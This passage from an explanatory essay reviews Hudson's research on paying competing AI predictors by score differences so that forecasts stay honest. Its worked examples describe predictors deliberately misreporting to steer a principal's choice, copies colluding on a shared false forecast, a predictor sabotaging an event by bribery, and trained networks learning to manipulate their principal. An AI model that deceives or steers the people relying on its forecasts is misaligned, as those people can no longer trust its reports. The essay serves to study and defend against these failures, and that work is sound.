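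None of these rules strictly rewards honesty about an action that the principal never takes, but competition limits how inaccurate such a report can be. If predictor 1 badly misdescribes a rejected action, predictor 2 can exaggerate how good that action is just enough to make the principal take it. Predictor 2 benefits if its report is still more accurate than predictor 1's.

Suppose predictors are scored with the quadratic score and the principal believes the more favourable report. If the chosen action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the rejected one has a 45% chance, equilibrium reports on the rejected action must lie between 40% and 50%. If the rejected action's true chance is only 25%, any report from 0% to 50% is possible in equilibrium. The logarithmic score penalises confident errors more heavily, which in this second case rules out reports below about 8%. The principal therefore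 gets fairly accurate forecasts for alternatives almost as good as the chosen action, but much weaker guarantees for poor ones.

Hudson shows that a different rule makes honesty strictly best for every action. The principal takes the best-looking action only if the predictors agree about every action. Otherwise, it takes one they disagree about. Any lie therefore risks being tested. But even the slightest error in a report would also trigger a test, so the principal could end up taking an arbitrary action, possibly a disastrous one.

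Limited randomisation is safer. The hospital could usually give the treatment that looks best, occasionally give another that looks acceptable, and never give one that looks unacceptable. A lone predictor could exploit this by making a good treatment look unacceptable, because the hospital would then never test the claim. A rival predictor would gain by correcting the false report. Hudson proves that if the principal believes the most favourable reports, then in equilibrium every action with a positive chance of being taken gets an honest forecast, and each action is as likely to be taken as if the principal knew the truth. The principal must randomise in a fairly regular way for this to hold. For example, a better report about an action must not cause the principal to rule it out. These forecasts would be useful for training an AI system on the predicted consequences of acceptable actions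 that the principal didn't take. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that have no chance of being taken, but Hudson notes that it is still useful to know which actions are too bad to consider.

### Does any other score work?

Hudson's uniqueness theorem concerns symmetric scores, which treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike. If such a score "can be quasi-strictly proper when paired with a decision rule" for any complete and transitive preferences, it must be a score difference, possibly plus a function of the rivals' reports. Preferences are *complete* if the principal can compare any two distributions of outcomes, and *transitive* if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C.

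The theorem also needs a condition that Hudson builds into the definition of success for several predictors. Whatever action the principal takes and whatever its rivals reported, each predictor must do strictly best by having described that action honestly. Without this condition, a designer could alter the payments for combinations of reports that never occur in equilibrium. The principal would still take the right action, but the payments would no longer be a score difference everywhere.

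Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build in the score difference deliberately. That seems right for symmetric scores, but the theorem doesn't rule out a score that includes the principal's preferences. The choice between these scores depends partly on what the principal can judge well. A principal who pays for utility must evaluate one outcome after the fact. Using the score difference leaves preferences out of the payments, but the principal must then compare whole distributions of outcomes before acting, and these may be too large for a person to take in.

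### Vaguely specified actions

The argument assumes that q_a doesn't depend on the reports. This assumption fails if the description of an action leaves open something that a report can influence. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A discouraging forecast might lead the diner to choose a cheap dish, which they then enjoy less. The forecast then influences the outcome even with the action fixed, so the influence slope is no longer zero.

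Believing the more favourable report then has a drawback, because only that report influences the outcome within the action. Suppose the chance that the diner enjoys a certain restaurant depends on the forecast they believe, with a slope of 0.8 and a fixed point of 0.5. Both predictors report 50%. If one switches to 100%, the diner believes it, orders more ambitiously and has a 90% chance of enjoying the meal. Under the quadratic score, the switching predictor expects to gain 0.15, just as the published AI did when its rival's report stayed hidden. If the diner averaged the reports, the predictor would expect to lose 0.05 by switching. A principal who can't describe its actions precisely may therefore do better by averaging two predictors' reports.

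The more direct remedy is to specify the actions in more detail, down to the individual dish. The list of actions may be enormous, but the principal doesn't need a forecast for each one. It can divide the list in half, ask what would happen if it chose from each half, keep the better half, and repeat. Finding the best of 1,024 meals takes 10 comparisons, and the best of a million takes about 20.

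The predictors know how the principal will continue the search, so an honest forecast for "choose something from this half" describes the best meal in that half. Hudson proves that predictors still have an incentive to be honest in this search if their payments include no extra function of their rivals' reports. That function was harmless when everyone reported once and simultaneously, but in a longer search, an early report can change what rivals report later, and so change the predictor's own payment.

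The principal could shorten the search further by first asking a capable predictor, scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule, which action the principal will eventually choose. The competing predictors then forecast the consequences of that action and of choosing from all the others. If the guess is correct, one comparison is enough to confirm it.

Asking about actions in more detail helps only with what the principal controls. If someone leaks the AIs' private answers about the bank, depositors will react to those answers as well as to the headline, no matter how many possible headlines the editor asked about.

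## What must the predictors share besides equal influence?

When a principal asks what would follow from each action, a predictor gains nothing by steering the choice if its rival's forecast is correct for every action. Hudson's theorems assume that every predictor knows q_a, the true distribution of outcomes under each action a. Without that assumption, an honest predictor expects to outscore its rival by D(q_a, r_a), the divergence of the rival's report r_a from the truth, so it does best under the action for which this divergence is largest.

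### A rival that knows less

In the extreme case, the rival has no information and reports that every outcome is equally likely under every action. Its score is then constant, like that of a fixed 50% benchmark, so it cancels none of the incentive to manipulate outcomes.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, where the true chances are 50% for action 1 and 25% for action 2, a lone predictor gained 0.131 by claiming only 20% for action 1. Suppose this predictor now has a rival that reports 50% for both actions, and the principal averages their reports. If the informed predictor is honest, the averages are 50% and 37.5%, and the principal takes action 1. If it claims 20% for action 1, the averages are 35% and 37.5%, and the principal takes action 2. The informed predictor gains 0.131 by misreporting, the same as it did without a rival.

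A single blind spot in one model can give the other an incentive to misreport. Suppose two models predict whether a viewer will enjoy each film on offer, and one of them always gives *Pulp Fiction* no chance. The viewer believes the more favourable report on each film. Both models correctly give another film an 80% chance, while the true chance for *Pulp Fiction* is 60%. If the better model reports honestly, the viewer picks the other film and neither model gains. If it reports 81% for *Pulp Fiction*, the viewer picks that instead. The better model is then off by 21 points and its rival by 60, so it gains 0.316 under the quadratic score. The weaker model would score better if the viewer chose the other film, but it has no information showing that its forecast is wrong.

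Small differences in knowledge create small incentives to manipulate the outcome. If the rival's forecasts are never off by more than 5 percentage points, an informed predictor can gain at most 0.05² = 0.0025 by steering the outcome, compared with up to 0.25 for a lone predictor. The informed predictor would also have to guess where its rival's forecasts are inaccurate. Hudson hopes that models of similar ability might therefore not find manipulation worthwhile, but he doesn't expect this to hold for sufficiently powerful models.

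### Private information

The problem is harder when each predictor knows something that the other doesn't. Suppose a hospital must choose between surgery and a drug, and both predictors know that the drug works 60% of the time. Each predictor also privately sees a sign about the surgery, which is equally likely to be good or bad and is independent of the other predictor's sign. Surgery works 80% of the time after two good signs, 50% after one of each, and 20% after two bad signs. A predictor that sees a good sign therefore gives surgery a 65% chance of working, and one that sees a bad sign gives it 35%. The hospital averages the two reported chances and operates if the average is above 60%.

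If both predictors report what they believe, the hospital operates only after two good signs, which is the right policy. But a predictor that sees a bad sign can do better by reporting 56%. If its rival has seen a good sign and reports 65%, the average is 60.5% and the hospital operates. The surgery then has a 50% chance of working, so the predictor is off by 6 points and its rival by 15, and the predictor gains 0.019. If the rival has also seen a bad sign, the average is only 45.5%, the hospital uses the drug, and the false report doesn't hurt the predictor's score. The false report therefore raises the predictor's score on average, and some patients get an operation that is less likely to work than the drug.

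A report on surgery affects the score only if the hospital operates, and the hospital operates only if the rival's report was high. Each predictor therefore does best by forecasting the result *given that the hospital chose surgery*, which differs from what it believes beforehand. Hudson identifies this as a major obstacle. He spent much of his project looking for a score and a decision rule that would reward honesty despite private information, and came to doubt that such a pair exists.

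He conjectures that asking the predictors repeatedly could help. If they share prior beliefs, receive private signals and keep making public predictions, then under some score and decision rule they would converge on the beliefs they would hold if they pooled everything they knew. He has not proved this, because a predictor might make a false prediction early to lead its rival into a bigger mistake later.

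An example in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) shows how such a lie could work. One signal about a number is too high and another is too low by the same amount, so anyone who learns both can find the exact number by averaging them. Suppose Alice has one signal and Bob the other, and they predict in the order Alice, Bob, Alice. If Alice's first prediction is honest, Bob can give the exact answer and Alice has nothing to add. If she lies, Bob gets the answer wrong, and Alice can work out his signal from his mistake and correct him. According to the paper, a mechanism that prevents this for three predictions extends easily to any number of experts in any order. But the example concerns a market scoring rule, so it doesn't settle Hudson's conjecture.

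A principal who can judge how good an outcome was can more simply ask one predictor to recommend an action and reward it in proportion to the value of the result. The principal can then ask another predictor to forecast what the recommended action will lead to, and reward it with an ordinary proper score. The forecaster has no say in the choice, and the recommender isn't rewarded for accuracy, so both have reason to be honest even if they know different things. However, this arrangement doesn't pool their knowledge.

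### A prize for the best forecast

With a fixed prize for the best forecast, one forecaster's gain is still the others' loss, but forecasters who care only about winning behave differently, as Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*. In their model, the forecaster closest to the result wins, with ties broken at random. All the forecasters know the true probabilities, and their forecasts don't affect the events.

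Suppose five forecasters know that an event has a 60% chance. In one equilibrium, three of them report 100% and two report 0%. Each of the three wins with probability 0.6/3 = 0.2, and each of the two wins with probability 0.4/2 = 0.2. If one of the three honestly reported 60% instead, it would face two rivals at 100% and two at 0%. It would never win, because two of those rivals would be exactly right whatever happened. Under the score difference, the same honest report would earn 0.26 on average.

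The results of Frongillo and colleagues hold only if there are enough forecasters relative to p₀, the probability of the least likely outcome. With several events, an outcome specifies which of them happen and which don't.

| Result | Forecasters required | One event with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| In every equilibrium without randomising, all reports are 0 or 1 | more than 1/p₀ | 3 |
| Such an equilibrium is sure to exist | at least 2/p₀ | 5 |
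| In every equilibrium where all randomise in the same way, all reports are 0 or 1 | more than 43 and more than (32/p₀) ln(1/p₀) | 74 |

These numbers grow quickly as events are added. With ten yes-or-no events, p₀ is at most 1/1,024, so even the weakest condition requires more than 1,024 forecasters. None of the conditions can hold for two forecasters, and Frongillo and colleagues leave small groups as an open question.

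A prize can also give two predictors a reason to abandon an honest forecast they agree on. Suppose the newspaper prints the average of two AIs' forecasts, and both honestly forecast a 10% chance of a bank run. Neither AI gains by changing its forecast if they are rewarded by the score difference, but under a prize, an AI that switches to 9% wins whenever there is no run. With the prize, it is an equilibrium for both AIs to announce that a run is impossible, even though the run then has an 8% chance.

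Attitudes to risk matter for the same reason. Two predictors that make the same forecast both score zero whatever happens, so switching to a different forecast is a gamble. A predictor that likes risk, or whose employer rewards only large wins, may take that gamble even if it lowers its average score.

### Acting on the event directly

The cancellation applies only to influence that predictors have through their reports. A predictor that can also act in the world can gain by making its rival's forecast wrong.

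Suppose everyone expects Bob to win an election with 90% probability. One predictor bribes him to drop out and reports that he has no chance, while its rival, unaware of the bribe, reports 90%. The rival's quadratic penalty is 0.81 and the briber's is zero, so the briber gains 0.81. A lone predictor that could fix the result would gain only 0.09, the expected penalty for an honest 90%, whichever way it fixed the result. With a rival, making Bob's victory certain gains just 0.01. Competition therefore makes the gain from this sabotage nine times as large and rewards the predictor for causing a surprise.

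Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a prediction market on terrorist attacks may give people an incentive to carry one out, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may reward sabotage. They study mechanisms that never reward anyone for causing an outcome the principal dislikes. In the worst case, these cost the principal more than other mechanisms by a factor proportional to the number of participants.

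The score difference can't meet that standard when two predictors disagree about an event the principal cares about, because one of them always benefits from the outcome the principal dislikes. The principal must therefore find another way to prevent predictors from influencing the event. This is easier with a model that can only output forecasts than with a human expert or an AI agent that can also send messages and spend money.

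A predictor may also care about the outcome for reasons unrelated to its score, as when a manager forecasts the success of their own project. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) calls the usual assumption that experts have no such interest "patently false" in many real uses. The score difference removes an incentive that the scoring created, but it does not offset a stake the predictor already had.

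### Copies and shared goals

Running the same model twice is an easy way to get two predictors with the same beliefs, and Hudson is less concerned about differences in information when both predictors are in one model. But his argument requires each predictor to treat its rival's report as fixed. A model that knows it is competing against a copy might reason that the copy will report whatever it reports. It would then expect a score of zero for every possible report. It would have no incentive to manipulate the event, but also none to be accurate, so even a weak preference about the outcome could determine its forecast.

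Hudson's solution is a predictor that follows *causal decision theory*, which evaluates a choice only by what it causes. Such a predictor would treat the copy's report as outside its control, even while expecting the copy to report the same number. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a trained model reasons this way.

Predictors may also cooperate because they both want something other than a high score. Suppose an event has a 60% chance whatever anyone reports, and two predictors both want the principal to believe that it is 80%. If each were rewarded by its own quadratic score, reporting 80% would lower its expected score by 0.04. If each is rewarded by the difference between its score and the other's, reporting 80% together does not change either reward, because both are equally wrong.

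The payments still sum to zero, so the predictors have no joint gain to split within the game, and either could gain 0.04 by going back to 60%. But two predictors could keep to the agreement if each values the deception at more than 0.04, or if they expect to punish each other for defecting. I think this is the most serious weakness for AI systems trained in similar ways, because they could end up with the same unintended goal.

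### Coalitions that leave someone out

With three or more predictors, some can profit within the game at another's expense. Chun and Shachter prove this for Kilgour and Gerchak's rule and yes-or-no events in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012). Whenever the members of a coalition disagree, they can guarantee themselves a higher total payment by coordinating their reports, as long as the coalition excludes at least one predictor.

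Suppose three experts believe an event has a 40%, 50% and 90% chance. If the experts at 50% and 90% both report 70%, their combined payment rises by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and the third expert loses 0.04. The two need a way to split the gain, because otherwise the expert who believed 50% is worse off by 0.40 if the event doesn't happen. The principal sees two experts agree and never learns how far apart their beliefs were.

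Two predictors can't guarantee themselves a joint gain by colluding, because their payments always sum to zero. For larger groups, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, found a rule under which no coalition can guarantee itself a gain. In its simplest version, which works if nobody may report exactly 0 or 1, each of the n predictors receives its own quadratic score minus (n − 1)² times the score that the average of the others' reports would earn. For three predictors, the multiplier is 4.

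That rule would be a poor choice for forecasts that can influence events, because the predictability term cancels only if the principal subtracts exactly one rival's worth of score. Suppose three newspaper AIs agree on a 90% chance of a bank run. A lone predictor with that forecast scores 0.8 higher if the run happens than if it doesn't. Under the simple version of Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, that difference becomes 0.8 − 4 × 0.8 = −2.4 for each AI. Each AI therefore scores 2.4 higher if the run doesn't happen, which is three times the lone predictor's stake in the opposite direction, and would gain by making the run less certain. The full rule adds a term that depends on the probability the others gave to the actual result, but with three or more predictors, no version of this term allowed by their theorem reduces the stake to zero.

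Neyman and Roughgarden also left open whether a rule could prevent collusion that raises the coalition's expected total in every member's opinion but doesn't guarantee a gain. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) claims to provide such mechanisms. To be useful for forecasts that influence events, they would also have to ensure that predictors have no stake in the outcome when they agree. The plain score difference does this for any number of predictors, but it prevents collusion for a share of the payments only when there are two. A third AI made honest agreement more stable in the bank run, but a principal who adds one must also keep any two of the AIs from coordinating against the other.

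## Has the cancellation been shown in trained models?

A neural network may not learn to be honest even when honesty is a proven equilibrium, so Hudson trained small networks in a simulated decision problem and compared those that kept their own score with those that received the score difference. As of late 2026, this appears to be the only published experiment on the method.

### The simulated decision

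The simulation has eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialised neural network defines the true probability of each outcome given the context and action. Another network learns to predict those probabilities by minimising cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

The principal is also simulated. It has a random utility function and calculates each action's expected utility from the forecasts, using the more favourable forecast when two disagree about an action. It then chooses by *softmax*, which makes the chance of each action proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, so actions with higher expected utility are more likely but every action has some chance. The experiment therefore matches Hudson's theorem on randomised choice more closely than his main theorem, in which the principal always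 takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Training improves a network by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to its parameters raise the score fastest. Developers would normally treat the principal's action as fixed when computing the gradient. Hudson also included how the forecasts changed the chance of each action, so a network could raise its score by steering the principal. He calls this the simplest way to build the problem into a toy environment.

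### An identical copy and a noisy one

In the version Hudson calls *exact*, the rival is a copy of the network that makes identical predictions. The training step holds the copy's predictions fixed. Otherwise the difference between the two scores would stay at zero, and the network would learn nothing.

The other version uses *dropout*, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Running the same network twice with different parts switched off produces two slightly different predictions. Hudson updated the network once for each prediction, holding the other prediction fixed. He applied dropout to all the networks, including those trained without a competing prediction, so that any difference between them would come from the scoring.

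Both versions keep the predictors nearly symmetric. A network and its identical copy have the same beliefs and the same influence on the principal. With dropout, one prediction may be more accurate or more influential in a given draw, but which one is random. Dropout also removes the need to train a second model, as Hudson notes in his final report on the project's grant, on Manifund's *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI* page.

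With an identical copy, the incentive to steer the principal cancels exactly. Let π_a be the chance that the principal takes action a, p_a the network's forecast for that action, r_a the rival's forecast and q_a the truth. The network's expected payment is

J = Σ π_a·[S(p_a, q_a) − S(r_a, q_a)],

where the sum runs over all actions. Changing any parameter of the network slightly, with the rival's forecasts fixed, changes J by

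dJ = Σ π_a·dS(p_a, q_a) + Σ dπ_a·[S(p_a, q_a) − S(r_a, q_a)].

The first sum rewards a better forecast for each action, in proportion to the chance that the principal takes it. The second sum is the gain from changing those chances. If the rival is an identical copy, every bracket in the second sum is zero, as the influence term was when two predictors made equal reports. This holds at every step of training, no matter how inaccurate the forecasts are.

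The remaining update is the same as if no gradient had passed through the principal's choice. The exact version was therefore almost certain to prevent manipulation here, so its success mainly confirms the algebra. The dropout version is a more informative test because its two predictions usually differ.

### Preventing manipulation

Hudson's first experiment compared both versions with training without a rival. He measured accuracy in two ways, once taking account of which actions the principal chose and once counting all eight equally.

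The networks without a rival gained the most accuracy on chosen actions, because they steered the principal towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. When the two measures diverged, the principal's utility stopped improving. A principal that checked only the forecasts it acted on would have rated these networks best.

With either kind of rival, accuracy improved on both measures and the principal's utility kept rising. These networks were also slightly more accurate on chosen actions, but this was harmless because actions with higher utility tended to have more predictable outcomes. For each kind of rival, the differences in accuracy and utility from the networks without a rival were statistically significant. Hudson shows the results as curves and gives no effect sizes in the text.

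He attributes the decline without a rival to a feedback loop. The less accurate the network's forecast for an action, the more the network gains by keeping the principal from choosing that action, and correcting the forecast would make the principal more likely to choose it.

Othman and Sandholm's example can illustrate this loop numerically. In it, action 1 has a 50% chance of a good outcome and action 2 has a 25% chance. Suppose a good outcome is worth 10 units of utility to a principal who chooses by softmax, and the forecast for action 2 stays at the correct 25%. The table gives the gradient of the expected logarithmic score with respect to the forecast for action 1. A positive gradient pushes the forecast up.

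| Forecast for action 1 | Chance of taking action 1 | Push from accuracy | Push from influence | Total without a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 0 | −0.092 | −0.092 |
| 40% | 82% | +0.341 | −0.226 | +0.115 |
| 20% | 38% | +0.708 | −0.832 | −0.124 |
| 10% | 18% | +0.811 | −0.957 | −0.146 |
| 5% | 12% | +1.129 | −1.009 | +0.120 |

Without a rival, a network that starts at the correct 50% drifts only to about 47%. If it starts below about 26%, as an untrained network easily could, training moves the forecast further from the truth until it settles near 6%. When the rival is an identical copy, only the push toward accuracy remains, and the forecast moves to 50% from any of these starting points.

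### Removing manipulation

The second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Hudson retrained them with each kind of rival and with *stop-gradient* training, which keeps the ordinary score but removes the gradient through the principal's choice. Treutlein and Hudson had earlier studied this method for a single predictor in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

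The exact version behaved like stop-gradient training, as the algebra implies. The dropout version reduced manipulation faster, levelled off at a higher accuracy and gave the principal more utility. Only the dropout results therefore support Hudson's claim that the score difference removes manipulation better than removing the incentive directly.

The evidence for dropout's advantage is mixed. Dropout's results differed from those of stop-gradient training by a statistically significant amount, but not from those of the exact version. These last two procedures are nearly the same, so a real advantage over one should also be an advantage over the other.

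Hudson offers two speculative explanations for the faster improvement. In the December 2024 preprint, he suggests that the principal chose a wider range of actions during training. This would help because a network learns little about actions the principal rarely takes. In the conference version, he suggests that slight differences between the two predictions let the gradient get "un-stuck", because the more accurate predictor gains if the principal chooses an action on which the predictions differ.

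To see how this second explanation would work in the example, suppose a network has become stuck near 6% for action 1, and dropout produces predictions of 5% and 8%. The principal believes the 8% prediction. It is closer to the true 50%, so it scores better than the other whenever the principal takes action 1, and raising it makes the principal more likely to do so. In this example, the extra incentive strengthens the upward push on the 8% prediction by about a third.

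If the principal averaged the two predictions, the less accurate predictor would have the opposite incentive, which would offset much of this effect. But Hudson saw no major change when he switched to averaging, so there may be another cause. One possibility is the number of updates, since the dropout version makes two for each pair of predictions and the main text doesn't state whether the other networks received as many. More updates could explain faster learning, but they would less easily explain the higher final accuracy.

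Hudson also found no major change in his results when he:

- replaced the logarithmic score with the quadratic score,
- used more than two predictions in the score difference,
- trained the network on historical data first, or
- let the principal choose only among actions with above-median expected utility.

The last of these checks is useful because ordinary softmax gives every action some chance, which a principal with unacceptable options could not allow.

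### When the principal makes a definite choice

A human principal usually picks one action instead of assigning a probability to each. Treutlein and Oesterheld have pointed out that small changes in a forecast then almost never change the action, so gradient training improves the forecast for the current action but doesn't train the predictor to make another action look better or worse.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, a lone predictor gained by claiming only a 20% chance for action 1. If the principal always takes the action with the better forecast, gradient training that starts from honest forecasts won't produce this lie, because lowering the forecast from 50% to 49% doesn't change the choice. But training won't correct the lie either if two networks both report 20%. The principal then takes action 2, and neither network gains by reporting 21%. A network gains only if its forecast jumps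 past 25%, and the gradient at 20% doesn't reflect that gain.

With a definite choice, training on the score difference is therefore equivalent to stop-gradient training. Treutlein and Oesterheld suggest making the principal try every action during training. Another option is an optimiser that makes large changes, such as random search. The choice of score matters more for such an optimiser than for one that takes small steps, because a large change could reach the 20% lie under an ordinary score, whereas honesty would remain optimal under the score difference.

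Softmax avoided the difficulty in Hudson's simulation because it made the choice change smoothly with the forecasts. It also created a gradient through which the predictor could learn to manipulate, and developers could leave that gradient out. Hudson lists other ways a predictor might learn to manipulate without such a gradient, none of which the experiments include. The predictor might search for the prediction with the highest expected score, or generalise badly from historical data to cases where it has influence. Developers or markets might also favour manipulative models when choosing among several, or developers might train models without gradients.

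Hudson worries most about predictors that deliberately search for a high score, and he doubts that experiments on current models can reveal much about them. He still sees a use for larger experiments, which could expose problems that don't appear in small networks. He has proposed one that would repeatedly select among models to produce a manipulative predictor, then use its forecasts to train another model with human feedback. He expects the second model to learn to make events predictable instead of learning what people want.

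### Untested conditions

In the simulation, forecasts affected outcomes only through the principal's action. No network made an unconditional prediction that could fulfil itself, as in the bank run example, so the results for averaging, random publication and sequential reports are still supported only by mathematics.

Hudson didn't test unequal influence either, and training against an identical copy could not have revealed its effects. The copy always gives the same report, so the influence term is zero even if readers see only one of the two reports. In the earlier example of one published and one hidden report, gradient training against a copy would lead the published network to report the fixed point, even though announcing certainty would score higher if the hidden rival kept reporting the fixed point. A direct test would use two separately trained networks and publish the reports of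 only one.

Training the networks separately would also make it possible to test predictors that know different things. Hudson's grant proposal on Manifund included experiments with incomplete information, and he said in his final report that private information made no difference in the toy model. He presents the dropout version as evidence on this question, but the published robustness checks include no networks trained on different data. Dropout makes one network's predictions disagree at random, but the network has the same information each time. In the earlier hospital example, a predictor exploited a sign that its rival could not see, and Hudson's experiments don't show that training would prevent this.

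Hudson calls for tests in more complex environments, especially with real data, but none appears to have been published since the conference version came out in 2025.

Hudson has since moved on to studying other properties of safe goals. He founded Principled Agents, a nonprofit whose research includes how to specify goals that give an AI system no reason to resist correction or shutdown. In a comment supporting the group's request for funding from December 2026, Treutlein advised Hudson to try ideas early on frontier models and realistic tasks, and said Hudson was interested in doing so.
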